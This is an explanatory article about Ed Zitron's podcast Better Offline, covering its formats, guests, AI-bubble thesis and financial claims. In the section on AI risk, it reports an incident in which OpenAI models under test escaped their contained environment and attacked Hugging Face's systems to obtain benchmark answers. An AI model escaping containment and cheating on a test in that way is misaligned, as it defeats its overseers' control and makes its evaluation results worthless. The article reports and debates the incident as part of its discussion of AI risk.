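# Better Offline: Ed Zitron's technology podcast and its case that AI is a bubble

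## What is Better Offline, and how is an episode made?

Better Offline is a weekly podcast about the technology industry, hosted by Ed Zitron, an English writer and publicist. The podcast network Cool Zone Media produces it with iHeartMedia, a US radio and podcast company. The first full episodes came out in February 2024. The show began by covering technology companies in general, but Zitron now regularly uses it to argue that generative AI (systems such as ChatGPT and Claude that produce text, code, images or video) is a financial bubble. He argues that companies are investing far more in AI than it can earn, so prices and spending must eventually collapse.

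### The host and the network

Zitron started as a games journalist, wrote for the magazine PC Zone until around 2008, and moved into public relations. In 2013 he founded his own agency, EZPR, which he was still running when Better Offline launched, and he has written two books about public relations. He started his newsletter, Where's Your Ed At, in 2020. Before Better Offline, he also made The Scumbag, a satirical podcast about the darker parts of the internet that ran from 2016 to 2018, and later 15 Minutes in Hell, a series of quarter-hour interviews.

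In a *Numlock Sunday* interview shortly before the launch, Zitron told Walt Hickey that the agency lets him watch founders build and describe their products and then watch journalists decide what to make of them. He called himself a technology enthusiast and said he wanted to avoid both hype and coverage that stops at "tech is bad". The day job also matters to listeners because he has earned money promoting the sort of company he attacks. Three weeks after the launch, in The Nation's *Silicon Valley Deserves Your Anger, With Ed Zitron* (2024), he told the technology critic Paris Marx about a client who in 2016 was already promising a chatbot that would take in everything a customer knew and answer questions about it.

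Zitron told Hickey that Cool Zone Media approached him in late 2023 with the idea for a weekly technology programme, because his newsletter had roughly the voice that people at the network had been discussing.

iHeartMedia (2021) had announced Cool Zone Media on 16 August 2021 as a home for progressive journalism. Robert Evans, an investigative reporter best known for Behind the Bastards, a podcast about the lives of history's villains, became head of content. Sophie Lichterman, an executive producer at iHeartMedia's podcast arm, became head of creative. The name comes from a phrase that went round in 2020, "the Cool Zone", for periods of history in which anything seems possible. Five years on, iHeartMedia (2026) put the network's output at 27 podcasts and more than 4,450 episodes.

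It is hard to tell from outside how separate Cool Zone Media is from iHeartMedia. iHeartMedia's announcements describe Cool Zone Media as a network that it distributes, but Zitron told Hickey that it was part of iHeartRadio, one of the names under which iHeartMedia publishes. Podnews' *Better Offline*, a directory entry that draws on the show's public feed, credits the programme jointly to Cool Zone Media and iHeartPodcasts and carries an iHeartMedia copyright notice. The show criticises the damage that large companies do in pursuit of scale, and its own distributor called itself the number one podcast publisher in the world in the 2021 announcement.

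### The rot economy

The first episode took its title and thesis from an essay Zitron had published in the newsletter in February 2023. "Rot economy" is his name for an economy in which technology companies pursue growth at the expense of their products and users. Investors reward a company for showing more revenue or a larger market share every quarter, whether or not the product has improved. A company running short of new customers can still report growth by getting more out of existing ones. It can put more advertising into search results, show people fewer posts from friends and more videos from strangers, or fill a "free" app with small purchases. Each change slightly improves the quarter's results but makes the product slightly worse. Zitron told Hickey that the underlying mistake is "conflating scale with success".

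Zitron (2024) writes in *Software Has Eaten The Media*, an essay in the newsletter, that public technology companies added $2.4 trillion to their market value in 2023, while technology firms laid off more than 260,000 workers. The comparison is loose, as he partly concedes, because only the layoff figure includes private companies.

Timing is a harder problem for the theory. Companies also chased growth in the 2010s, and Zitron speaks well of that decade. He told Marx that the industry had largely kept its promises then, with streaming, cloud storage and phones that improved noticeably with each model, and he called Google Docs "an incredible human achievement". If companies were chasing growth all along, that alone cannot explain why products got worse later.

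In *The Rot-Com Bubble*, an episode of 5 June 2024, Zitron argues that the tech industry has run out of easy growth. According to the episode description in MyPodcastData's *Explore every episode of the podcast Better Offline*, a listing of the show's feed, only about 100 million people came online for the first time between 2022 and 2023, and growth has slowed at almost every major web platform since 2021. In his account, the industry therefore needs something new to show investors, and has offered them the metaverse, cryptocurrency and generative AI in turn. This argument connects his complaints about search results to his claim that AI is a bubble, and explains why he treats AI as a symptom of an older problem.

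### The launch and the first month

A two-minute trailer came out on 14 February 2024. The first full episode in the feed is a review of Apple's Vision Pro headset, dated 21 February, followed by an episode on the rot economy, dated 24 February. In *Introducing*, the newsletter post that announced the show, Zitron presented the two together but numbered the rot economy episode 1 and the review 2. He has continued to call the rot economy episode the first, and later episodes build on it.

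The same post promised a mix of storytelling, interviews and panels on the "schemes and scams" of the industry. It named two sets of culprits, cryptocurrency promoters and venture capitalists. A month later Zitron, in *One Month of Better Offline*, ran through the six episodes released so far:

- The rot economy, in conversation with Robert Evans of Cool Zone Media.
- The Vision Pro, a $3,500 computer that the wearer straps to the face. Zitron had bought one with his own money and found it as exciting as it was frustrating. He also interviewed Joanna Stern of the Wall Street Journal, one of its early reviewers.
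- The Winklevoss twins, known for their part in the origins of Facebook, and the lending scheme through which customers of their cryptocurrency exchange, Gemini, lost more than a billion dollars.
- The metaverse, the loosely defined virtual world after which Mark Zuckerberg renamed Facebook in 2021. It occupied the industry for nearly two years by the episode's description, or for just over one by Zitron's own post.
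- Elon Musk's charitable foundation, which holds about $7 billion and, as a New York Times investigation had reported that week, regularly gave away too little to justify its tax break.
- Venture capital, again with Evans, and the charge that investors had set very clever people to work on very silly products.

None of the six is about AI, and AI does not come up in their descriptions. But Zitron was already criticising it in his newsletter and on other people's programmes before he did so on his own. In the middle of that month he told Marx that AI "costs too much and it does nothing", and in *Software Has Eaten The Media* he wrote that OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, was far from sustainable.

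Better Offline first took up the idea of an AI bubble on 10 April 2024, seven weeks after its launch, with *Are We At Peak AI?* *The AI Bubble Is Bursting* followed two days later. From then until early September, AI was the main subject of roughly a third of the episodes, going by the descriptions in MyPodcastData. The rest covered Google, Facebook, Tesla, monopolies, the satirical newspaper The Onion and, on one occasion, a Chinese glycine manufacturer that had become a joke on TikTok. In 2025, the show's standing description, as reproduced by Podnews, still mentioned cryptocurrency and venture capital but not AI. By August 2026, iHeartMedia was presenting the show as "a leading critical voice on artificial intelligence and the technology industry".

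### The formats

The best episode count comes from Omny Studio, which hosts the podcast's audio. On 6 November 2026, when Zitron (2026) published that week's monologue, Omny Studio listed 286 clips, presumably including the trailer and reruns. Among listing sites, Pod Engine's *Better Offline* has 290 episodes and StationLM's *Better Offline* has 298.

Early episodes mixed formats. The Vision Pro episode was part scripted review and part interview, and the rot economy episode was an essay that two people talked through. The formats became separate over the following year. The dates below come from MyPodcastData, except for the monologue's date, which comes from the podcast directory PodcastAI.

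| Format | Early example | Length |
|---|---|---|
| Scripted solo episode | 1 March 2024, *How The Winklevoss Twins Lost A Billion Dollars* | 47 min |
| One-to-one interview | 13 March 2024, *Musk's Uncharitable Charity* | 45 min |
| Two-part series | 10 and 12 April 2024, *Are We At Peak AI?* and *The AI Bubble Is Bursting* | 30 and 48 min |
| Episode built on internal documents | 25 April 2024, *The Man That Destroyed Google Search* | 31 min |
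| Studio session with several guests | 26 June 2024, *Where Did Tech's Magic Go?* | 94 min |
| Monologue | 21 March 2025, *We Need To Talk About CoreWeave* | 9 min |

The first five rows show the earliest episode of each format in the feed. The feed has no monologues up to September 2024, but by March 2025 Zitron was releasing one about every week.

Zitron makes most of his argument in scripted episodes. He speaks alone, usually for thirty to fifty minutes, and builds a case against a company, person or idea. *SoftBank and OpenAI's Dangerous Game*, from 14 March 2025, lasts 34 minutes. In 2024 he often gave part of these episodes to someone with direct experience of the subject. The 15 May 2024 episode on Sora, OpenAI's video generator, combined his case against the product with an interview with a filmmaker who had used it. From June 2024 the episode notes regularly link to a page of sources,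 so listeners can check at least some of his claims.

When Zitron has too much material for one episode, he splits it in two. In 2024 the first part usually came out on a Wednesday and the second on the Friday, and the second tended to deal with consequences. In the April pair, he used the Wednesday episode to describe four problems that he thought large language models, the systems behind chatbots, could hardly overcome, and the Friday episode to discuss the signs of a crash and the effects it would have. He used the same arrangement for Facebook in May, OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman in June, and the history of shareholder power in July.

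Monologues are the show's shortest format. They run about ten minutes, cover the week's news, and also tend to come out on Fridays. On 6 November 2026, three days after the US midterm elections, Zitron argued in a monologue that the Democrats' gains were a bad omen for AI investments. It ran 10 minutes and 25 seconds, and its notes linked to a Stateline report on voters rejecting data centers, the buildings that house the computers AI runs on, and to a Bloomberg article on the same subject. openpodme lists another monologue, of almost the same length, in which Zitron attacks a deal between OpenAI and the chipmaker Nvidia. Monologues have room for a reaction and a few links but little of the accounting that fills the longer episodes, so one quoted on its own doesn't give Zitron's full case.

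Interviews run from about half an hour to an hour. The economist Daron Acemoglu's interview in July 2024 lasted 33 minutes, and the monopoly critic Matt Stoller's that August lasted 58. The format had hardly changed by the autumn of 2026, when a conversation with Paris Marx about data centers lasted 54 minutes and a conversation about gambling lasted 39.

The long sessions with several guests began as "live-to-tape" episodes, recorded straight through as if they were going out live. Zitron made four between June and August 2024, some under the name Better Offlive. The longest, recorded in a Los Angeles studio, ran 113 minutes. These recordings look like the forerunner of Radio Better Offline, the panel he records in iHeartRadio's New York studio. PodcastAI lists two of these panels within eight days in March 2025, one of 87 minutes with three technology journalists and one of 66 minutes with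 the comedian Andy Richter. Panel conversations can wander, and guests can push back, which a script does not allow.

Some episodes are based on documents. *The Man That Destroyed Google Search* follows emails that Google executives exchanged in 2019, and for an episode of 22 May 2024 about Facebook's pursuit of growth, Zitron posted the documents on the newsletter's site. In the later "exclusives", he similarly presents leaked figures on the finances of AI companies. When the source is anonymous, listeners must take more on trust, because they cannot check the original as they can with a published email.

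The show also includes recordings of public events, and the network reruns older episodes. In 2025, Clarion West, a writers' organisation in Seattle, held a panel at which Zitron and the novelist Cory Doctorow discussed the rot economy and "enshittification", Doctorow's word for the way online platforms decay. The show first released the recording on 12 November 2025. Audible's *Better Offline* lists it again on 6 May 2026 as a "CZM Rewind", the network's label for a rerun, with the original date in the notes. Because of reruns like this, an episode count may be higher than the number of distinct episodes.

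### From newsletter to episode

Zitron said at the launch that the show would cover much of what he already wrote about, and many episodes begin as essays. This let him reuse ideas he had already worked out in his newsletter. The essay *Software Has Eaten The Media*, which he published soon after the show started, and the 27 March 2024 episode, *Rich Idiots Are Killing The Media To Please The Tech Industry*, are a good pair to compare.

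The essay opens with the rot economy and then applies it to three news organisations. The Messenger raised $50 million, hired 300 people and shut without notice on 1 February 2024. Sports Illustrated had been profitable when a brand-licensing company bought it in 2019. That company licensed a publisher to run the magazine, and the publisher fell behind on its payments and laid off most of the staff. Vice had just announced that it would stop publishing articles on its own sites. Zitron blames all three failures on executives who neither read nor write. He says they ran newsrooms like software startups and chased traffic from Google and Facebook until readers had no reason to come back. He presents small outlets that depend on their readers' loyalty as the solution. The rest of the essay covers Google's voice assistant, fake product reviews, Microsoft's AI advertising and the cost of running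 chatbots.

Judging by its description, the episode keeps the middle of the newsletter essay and drops the ends. It has the same three companies and the same culprits, an "executive sect" that does not read or write, and it again closes with how journalism might survive. It opens with a new figure, more than 30,000 media layoffs in three years, which gives listeners a sense of scale before the first story. The whole essay takes 16 minutes to read, by the newsletter's estimate. The episode spends 49 minutes on perhaps half of that material, so Zitron must have added a good deal, even allowing for advertisements and the slower pace of speech.

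Some of the material dates from before the launch, when Zitron told Hickey in an interview that people who do not read or write were running the media. His example was The Messenger, where he said two executives had been taking $1 million each out of $3 million in revenue. The claim in the essay is narrower, at $900,000 a year for the chief executive. Zitron had also told Hickey that the show would be him talking as usual, only "a little bit more careful", and the essay, at least, is more careful than the interview.

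The Google story went through the same stages, but the last ones went faster. On 14 March 2024 Zitron told Marx that Google's head of search, whose name he could not remember, had warned in 2019 about the influence of the advertising side. He said that Prabhakar Raghavan, who had run advertising, took over search the following year. The newsletter published the full version on 23 April as *The Man Who Killed Google Search*, with Raghavan as the villain, and the episode came out two days later.

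Material also moves from the podcast to the newsletter, whose site has carried a transcript of the Stoller interview. In his first month Zitron was so worried about annoying subscribers that he promised to email them about the show only once a month. By November 2026 the notes under each new monologue included a link for $10 off a year of the newsletter's paid edition.

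## Who appears on the show, and how do guests shape what it says?

Guests on Better Offline contribute reporting, arguments or working knowledge of technology. Some correct Zitron on details, and a few make more modest claims than he does. But most are sceptical of AI, so listeners seldom hear from the people whose work the show attacks.

### Reporters, critics and people who work with technology

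Reporters usually come on to discuss a story they have worked on, as Joanna Stern did with her Vision Pro review. The podcast directory Podurama lists an 18 March 2026 episode in which Rebecca Ungarino and Nick Devor of Barron's discussed prediction markets, where people bet on future events, and a 9 April episode in which Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz talked about investigating Sam Altman. These episodes depend least on Zitron's own opinions, because listeners can compare them with the published reporting.

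Cory Doctorow, Paris Marx and Edward Ongweso Jr., who writes the Tech Bubble newsletter, are among the critics who come on the show with an argument of their own. On 4 February 2026 David Gerard, who runs the AI-sceptic site Pivot to AI, opened a series called "Hater Season", which Audible lists as "an ongoing roundtable with tech's greatest haters". The joking name suggests that Zitron chose these guests partly for their attitude.

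Guests who build or test technology have seen how it performs. Steve Burke of GamersNexus, a YouTube channel that tests computer hardware, talked about Nvidia on 25 March 2026. The channel returned on 15 July to explain why AI had made other things expensive. Topics in StationLM's listing include memory chip prices and how few companies make the chips. Listeners can see this cost of the AI boom when they buy a computer, whatever they think of chatbots.

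At least six guests have appeared more than once. The counts below are minimums because they include only appearances that have a dated listing or that a guest mentions on air.

| Guest | Background | Appearances | Count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robert Evans | Head of content at Cool Zone Media | Rot economy and venture capital episodes, early 2024 | 2 |
| GamersNexus | Hardware testing | 25 March and 15 July 2026 | 2 |
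| Adam Becker | Science journalist and astrophysicist | 15 April and 16 September 2026 | 2 |
| Cal Newport | Computer scientist and author | 22 April and 16 September 2026 | 2 |
| Ed Elson | Host of a podcast about markets | 22 July and 5 August 2026 | 2 |
| Nik Suresh | Data consultant | 29 July 2026 and at least one earlier | 2 or more |

Newport's true total is probably higher, since Zitron calls him a frequent guest. Doctorow's Clarion West panel counts once, despite the rerun.

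### How a guest can change the argument

Nik Suresh runs a data consultancy in Melbourne and wrote an essay about the failure of companies' AI projects. In the transcript accompanying StationLM's *AI Mania Is Eviscerating Global Decision-Making w/ Nik Suresh* (2026), Zitron calls the essay one of the best pieces on AI he has read, "and not just because it confirms my biases".

Suresh's case is mostly about management. He said large companies have always been bad at technology projects, but they used to limit the damage by spending as little as possible. With AI, he said, they try to spend as much as they can, while managers competing for promotion tell the chief executive how well it is going. He also said that sensible people who feel a little faster using AI are alarmed by bosses who expect a hundredfold gain. By his argument, an AI tool can be useful and still be a bad purchase for a company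 whose main problem is something else. Zitron usually goes further and doubts that the tools do much at all.

Zitron then asked whether Suresh had really seen no AI project succeed in a year and a half, the essay's most striking claim, and said his audience was "going to eat this up". Suresh replied that he had seen no successes during sales and site visits in Australia and the United States, but that he had not seen every project in the world and that companies had not hired him to do the ones he saw. His firm also attracts clients who are tired of AI pitches, so he has some commercial interest in the claim. His testimony is useful, but one consultant's experience can't establish a failure rate.

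Suresh was more persuasive on why a chatbot struggles with a company's database. Zitron wondered whether Cortex, a tool from the data company Snowflake, was making things up. Suresh said the larger problem was that the rules for reading the data often exist only in employees' heads. One client's ledger had about 40 types of account, and the right ones to use depended on the calculation. A finance chief would notice a wildly wrong revenue figure, but might miss one off by 5 or 10 per cent. Suresh thought AI would find it easier to handle a system with narrow, well-designed requests. Zitron had just given an example from his Bloomberg terminal, a service for financial professionals, where he uses AI to write requests for data. He said it was the one use he had found for AI.

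### The April 2025 panel

Zitron and his guests have been much quicker to dismiss forecasts of what AI might become. In April 2025 he recorded a Radio Better Offline panel with Ongweso, Allison Morrow of CNN and Paris Martineau, then at the technology publication The Information. According to the show's notes, they discussed the collapse of the AI bubble, the reckoning the technology press would face when it burst, and "the goofy 'AI 2027' fan fiction".

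The AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group led by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, published the scenario AI 2027 that month. It describes AI companies automating their own research and reaching superhuman AI by the end of 2027. In one ending the AI kills humanity, and in another people slow down and keep control.

AI 2027 reads as a story, so "fan fiction" is a fair joke about its form. But it was meant as a forecast, and a critic would have to say which step was unlikely and why to show that it was a bad one. The episode notes link to the scenario and to a New York Times article about it, so listeners could judge for themselves. Most of the other links are about money, including one on SoftBank's borrowing to invest in OpenAI.

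### "Stopping The AI Safety Cult"

Seventeen months later, the question took up a whole episode. On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, the company that makes Claude. He had spent three years there and at OpenAI working on pretraining, the first and largest stage of building a model. *Sex, AI, and the Apocalypse* (Duncan, 2026) quotes from his farewell thread, in which he wrote that the people who make AI sincerely think it might wipe out humanity before the decade is over, and that this was not a marketing stunt. *I Agree With Jacob* (paddo, 2026) puts the thread's views at 169 million within five days.

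Zitron released *Stopping The AI Safety Cult* on 16 September, with Becker and Newport as guests. The episode description blames a religious cult of effective altruists and rationalists for talk of existential risk, the possibility that advanced AI causes human extinction or a permanent loss of human control.

Effective altruists try to work out how to do the most good with their money and careers, using evidence and calculation. Many work on global poverty or animal welfare, but an influential part of the movement gives priority to preventing human extinction. Rationalists try to reason better and avoid common errors of judgement. Their community formed largely online, around the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky and the forum LessWrong. In 2000 Yudkowsky co-founded the Singularity Institute, now called the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which came to focus on the dangers of advanced AI.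 The effective altruist and rationalist communities share many members and funders.

In *AI Is Already In Dangerous Hands*, published two days before the episode, Zitron (2026) gave his own reasons for dismissing Coxon. He complained that Coxon offered few specifics, and quoted the Fortune journalist Emily Forlini, who noted that the warning came without emails, screenshots or a project that someone could shut down. He also objected that Coxon had ignored harms already under way, such as lawsuits over a chatbot's part in a suicide and pollution from the gas turbines that power data centers. He thought Coxon made AI sound like an unstoppable creature, whereas he considers it "poorly-programmed cloud software" for which particular companies are responsible.

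The complaint about specifics is fair, because a warning based on inside knowledge should include them. The other two complaints are weaker arguments against the risk, since a person can worry about both present and future harms, and a company can be responsible for software it fails to control. Zitron also calls recursive self-improvement, in which AI trains better AI without people, "still-theoretical". The fully autonomous version is, but AI systems already do part of the research at the leading companies.

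Zitron's essay is mainly about Coxon's evidence. Duncan, a software engineer who was not on the episode, makes a fuller case about the community behind warnings that AI may destroy humanity. Huxiu's *研究员辞职警告AI可能毁灭人类 背后理性主义亚文化浮出水面* (2026), a Chinese version of Duncan's essay, describes a ceremony in Berkeley in December 2025 at which nearly 500 people, many of them from organisations that build AI or try to contain it, contemplated human extinction. The essay also covers allegations of psychological abuse and connects a violent splinter group with at least six killings.

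Huxiu's conclusion is more careful than the word "cult" suggests. Coxon's warning may well be sincere, but according to Huxiu, the people assessing AI and the people they assess belong to the same core circle of forty or fifty acquaintances. Huxiu proposes making assessors declare their interests, having outsiders repeat their work and putting independent bodies in charge of oversight, which someone who thinks the risk is real could also support.

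The cult explanation is also in some tension with one that Zitron and Becker had discussed in April. According to StationLM's *More, Everything, Forever With Adam Becker* (2026), a machine-written summary of that episode, that explanation was that the industry deliberately stirs up fear about jobs and extinction to justify its spending. A publicity campaign doesn't require the sincere belief that a cult does. Both explanations could be true if executives use other people's sincere fears, but showing that would require separate evidence about the executives.

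### The case for taking the risk seriously

The best reply to the episode starts from an incident in July 2026. According to Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism*, several OpenAI models escaped from the closed environment meant to contain them and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to get the answers to a benchmark on which OpenAI was testing them. Platformer calls it the first publicly known case of autonomous AI agents designing and carrying out such an attack.

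The argument for existential risk is that this kind of failure could also happen with more powerful systems. A system would pursue its goal by means that its makers did not want and failed to block. If it were much more capable than people, they might be unable to stop it or undo the damage. The argument doesn't depend on an AI being conscious or hating anyone, so objecting that Coxon treats software like a person doesn't refute it.

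Zitron's newsletter relies on Newport's account of the attack. Newport begins with the test, ExploitGym, a set of 869 cybersecurity scenarios. In most of them, a model has to break into a particular system, usually with a suggested weakness to exploit. This makes the hacking much less mysterious, since OpenAI had set its models a hacking exercise. But OpenAI still lost control of software it was testing, because the models were supposed to stay inside the test environment and instead attacked a real company, Hugging Face.

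Anthropic's staff also gave reasons to doubt that the warning was only publicity. Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science (research on making AI systems do what people intend) at the company, called Coxon correct and said Anthropic had no plan yet. Hubinger put the chance of extinction this decade at over 10 per cent, according to paddo, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said he agreed with Coxon more than he disagreed. Coxon had also given up shares that would have become his two months later. Newton (2026), in *The AI safety vibe shift*, grants that AI companies are flawed messengers who stand to gain a lot from such warnings, but thinks the warnings deserve attention. Newton discloses that his fiancé works at Anthropic.

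None of this shows that extinction is likely. Breaking into a company's servers is very different from killing everyone, and Hubinger's 10 per cent is a judgement, not an experimental result. Some people who work on AI are uneasy about how far such estimates have spread. In *One resignation turned the embers of AI fear into a wildfire*, the AI researcher Lambert (2026) says that some of the most extreme views of the risk reached the public because "fear sells". But Lambert also thinks people were ready to listen because of real events that year, including the Hugging Face attack and an OpenAI result on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow.

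### Does it matter who believes it?

A religious community could be right about AI, because where a belief comes from doesn't determine whether it is true. But the source matters when people ask the public to trust their judgement. If fifty researchers have read the same essays, worked for the same institutes and gone to the same ceremonies, their agreement is weaker evidence than that of fifty people who reached the same view separately. Hubinger, for example, used to work at Yudkowsky's institute, so his support for Coxon's view is not fully independent of the community that Duncan describes.

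The description of the September episode is therefore a reason to discount estimates like the 10 per cent figure, but not the Hugging Face attack, which happened regardless of what the people worried about it believe. By the same standard, Zitron's income from selling a newsletter about the AI bubble is a reason to check his figures, but it does not make them wrong.

Newport has also addressed the argument itself. In *The Case Against Superintelligence*, he spends about 66 minutes of his own podcast answering Yudkowsky, whose recent book is *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Answering the argument tests the belief better than a history of the people who hold it. Six days after the Better Offline episode, Newport was the guest on Becker's podcast, Dreaming Against The Machine. In *The Myth of AI Doom, with Cal Newport* (2026), the two discussed where ideas of AI doom come from and how to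 "shift the narrative".

### How often do guests disagree with Zitron?

Open disagreement seems uncommon, though a few conversations are too small a sample to show how often it happens. Suresh qualified his own claims and corrected some of Zitron's guesses, but he and Zitron agreed that companies were behaving absurdly. Becker and Zitron also largely agreed in April, when they mocked the investor Marc Andreessen for saying that he does not introspect and journalists for using AI to write. Becker mainly challenged the show's tone. He called his own podcast "a more optimistic version of this podcast" and argued that critics should also say what future they want. Zitron replied that good news was hard to find, and that listeners had emailed to call him a shill when he praised a projector he liked.

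The guest list does more to limit the range of views. Podurama and StationLM list more than a dozen guests between mid-March and mid-August 2026, and neither describes any of them as an employee of an AI developer, a safety researcher or an investor in AI companies. The economist Paul Kedrosky, who discussed the economics of AI on 7 April, comes closest because he is also a venture investor, but he is well known as a critic of AI spending.

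For example, a guest who had tested Claude Mythos, an Anthropic model, could have told listeners which software flaws it found and how serious they were. Anthropic restricted access to the model in April 2026, citing a leap in its ability to hack. The summary of the Becker episode treats the claim that Claude could find software flaws as a vague marketing gimmick, and Newport came on a week later to talk about Mythos.

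## What has the show argued about AI, and how have its claims held up?

Zitron's two main claims about AI on the show are that the technology had nearly stopped improving by 2024 and that AI companies cannot earn enough to cover their costs. He was wrong about the technology, which has improved enormously since then. He has been more accurate about the companies' finances. The losses he described in 2025 were real, but revenue has since grown much faster than he expected, and the collapse he predicts has not happened.

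### The four limits

The argument began in April 2024 with *Are We At Peak AI?* and *The AI Bubble Is Bursting*. Zitron saw four limits on generative AI: energy, computing power, false answers and training data. These limits mattered to his financial case because investors were paying for what AI might become, and were overpaying if it could not get much better.

The programmer Dan Luu later checked a batch of Zitron's predictions in *Ed Zitron's AI prediction track record* (2026). According to Luu, Zitron argued in 2024 that false answers were already as rare as they would ever be, which would have limited what AI could do. But a coding system can run a program it has written, read the error messages and try again until the program passes its tests. It still makes mistakes, but it can catch many of them. Developers also found ways to train models without fresh text from the internet, for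 example by having them practise tasks that a computer can mark.

The need for energy and computing power has so far raised costs without stopping progress. In April 2026 Anthropic agreed to spend more than $100 billion over ten years on up to 5 gigawatts of computing capacity, according to Axios' *Anthropic bites back in the compute wars with Amazon partnership* (2026). Five gigawatts is roughly the output of five large nuclear reactors.

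Zitron kept saying that models had stalled. Luu quotes him in December 2024 calling AI products "trapped in amber for over a year", and in January 2026 calling models "basically the same as they were a year ago". Luu notes that by mid-2026 Zitron had admitted to some limited improvement. That year Luu used AI to build a new text-search engine with a few minutes of human effort, which Luu thinks would once have cost more than a million dollars. In September 2026 OpenAI published its AI agents' solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the most famous in mathematics.

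### How the money argument works

Zitron's financial argument doesn't need the models to stand still. It has four steps:

1. Every answer takes computing power, so an AI company's costs rise as people use its product more.
2. Customers pay less than the company spends.
3. Investors, lenders and suppliers make up the difference.
4. Eventually they stop, and the company fails along with others that depend on its spending.

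The best numbers for trying this out come from an exclusive that Zitron released on 20 October 2025 as an episode and a newsletter article, *This Is How Much Anthropic and Cursor Spend On Amazon Web Services*. An anonymous source had given him Anthropic's monthly bills from Amazon's cloud computing business. The bills totalled $1.359 billion in 2024 and $2.66 billion in the first nine months of 2025. From press reports, Zitron estimated Anthropic's revenue for those nine months at $2.55 billion.

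Anthropic's Amazon bills for April to June 2025 added up to about $830 million, and Zitron estimated its revenue for those months at $787 million. By those figures, Anthropic was paying Amazon about $1.05 for every dollar it earned, before it paid its staff or Google, its other big cloud supplier. Investors were covering the gap, including with a $13 billion funding round that September. If they had stopped, Anthropic would have had to cut its spending or raise its prices very quickly.

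Zitron concluded that costs rose in a "near-linear fashion" with revenue, and that only ruinous price rises could make the company profitable. His own figures don't quite show that. Between January and September, the monthly Amazon bill rose by about $330 million and monthly revenue by about $500 million, so each extra dollar of revenue came with about 66 cents of extra Amazon costs. As a share of revenue, the bill fell from 227 per cent to 89 per cent. The bill also covered both training new models and inference, which Zitron said he could not separate. The distinction matters because a company doesn't have to train a new model each time it gains a customer.

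### Comparing the exclusive with Anthropic's filings

Anthropic has since had to disclose its finances to sell shares to the public. *'We must pay Google the difference'* (Dina, 2026) summarises Reuters' reporting on its draft prospectus, which put 2025 revenue at nearly $4.6 billion, twelve times the 2024 figure. Morningstar's *How Anthropic makes money* gives revenue for the second quarter of 2025, and Fortune reported the third-quarter figure from Anthropic's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on 2 November.

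| Period | Amazon bill, from Zitron's source | Revenue, Zitron's estimate | Revenue, later figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | $1.359 billion | $400–600 million | About $380 million |
| April–June 2025 | $830 million | $787 million | $787 million |
| July–September 2025 | $1.226 billion | $1.415 billion | $1.4 billion |

The 2024 figure in the last column is one twelfth of 2025 revenue. Zitron used the top of his range for that year, which made Anthropic look healthier than it was. His estimates for the two quarters of 2025 were almost exactly right.

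The later figures are consistent with the Amazon bills but don't confirm them. Dina reports that Anthropic spent $7.33 billion on computing and infrastructure in 2025, far more than it earned. That total is well above the Amazon bills, so it could also include the large Google bill that Zitron suspected but could not document.

The full-year figures also test his claim about costs. Computing costs tripled while revenue grew twelvefold, so Anthropic spent about $1.60 on computing for each dollar of revenue in 2025, down from about $6.40 in 2024. But the dollar gap between computing costs and revenue widened, and the operating loss grew from $2.98 billion to $8.06 billion, so Anthropic needed more outside money even as it became more efficient.

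### OpenAI's bill from Microsoft

Zitron's second exclusive, on 12 November 2025, was less accurate. *Here's How Much OpenAI Spends On Inference* used leaked documents to report that OpenAI had spent $3.77 billion on inference with Microsoft in 2024 and $8.67 billion in the first nine months of 2025. The documents also showed that Microsoft had received $493.8 million in 2024 and $865.9 million in those nine months as its share of OpenAI's revenue.

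Microsoft was supposed to receive 20 per cent of OpenAI's revenue, so Zitron multiplied the payments by five. That implied revenue of at least $4.33 billion for the nine months, about half of what OpenAI had spent on inference alone. He wrote that he could not see how OpenAI would reach the $13 billion it had projected for the year.

But OpenAI did meet the forecast, with 2025 revenue of $13.07 billion, according to Cape Fear Advisors' *OpenAI, adding it up*. If Zitron's implied figure had been all of its revenue up to September, OpenAI would have had to earn $8.7 billion in the last three months of the year. It earned only $5.7 billion in the first three months of 2026, so its payments to Microsoft cannot have been a simple fifth of its revenue. The Decoder's *Leaked finances hint that OpenAI's inference may be swallowing its revenue* mentions one possible reason, that Microsoft also shares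 some revenue with OpenAI. Zitron had written "at least" beside his revenue figures and mentioned Microsoft's payments to OpenAI, but he still used the low figures to cast doubt on the forecast.

Zitron's claims about costs have held up better. Cape Fear Advisors put OpenAI's 2025 costs at about $34 billion, or about $2.60 for every dollar it earned, with half of the total going to Microsoft.

If OpenAI sells answers for less than they cost to produce, gaining customers adds to its losses instead of helping to pay for research. Epoch AI's *Can AI companies become profitable?* estimates that while GPT-5 was OpenAI's main model, revenue exceeded the cost of inference, the computing used to produce answers, leaving a margin of about 30 per cent. Other running costs used up that margin, and research and Microsoft's share of revenue pushed the company into a loss. Epoch AI was estimating from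 outside the company, and documents obtained by Zitron suggest higher inference costs. Zitron made his own revenue estimate, but even the $4.3 billion that the press had reported for the first half of 2025 was less than the $5.02 billion that the documents show for inference.

### "Worse than the dot-com bubble"

In January 2026 Zitron moved from describing losses to predicting their consequences, in four episodes comparing AI with the dot-com bubble, the boom in internet shares that collapsed in 2000. In the last part, *AI Is Worse Than The Dot Com Bubble*, released on 30 January, Zitron (2026) argues that the earlier bubble at least left useful infrastructure behind. He thinks AI data centers will be almost worthless after a crash, because nobody has another profitable use for so many of the specialised chips inside them.

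He then listed what he feared would happen:

- Nvidia, which makes most of those chips, would lose 40 to 90 per cent of its revenue, perhaps within a couple of quarters.
- Microsoft, Google, Amazon and Meta would have to write off billions of dollars of equipment within a few years.
- Oracle might go bankrupt, or at least have to make severe cuts, because it had taken on $248 billion in leases and $56 billion in debt, mainly to serve OpenAI.
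- Venture capital for all but the youngest startups would dry up for years.

He introduced the list with "depending on how right I am", a qualification missing from the transcript's machine-written summary. The list gave few dates. He didn't say when Nvidia's fall would start, so nobody can judge that prediction yet.

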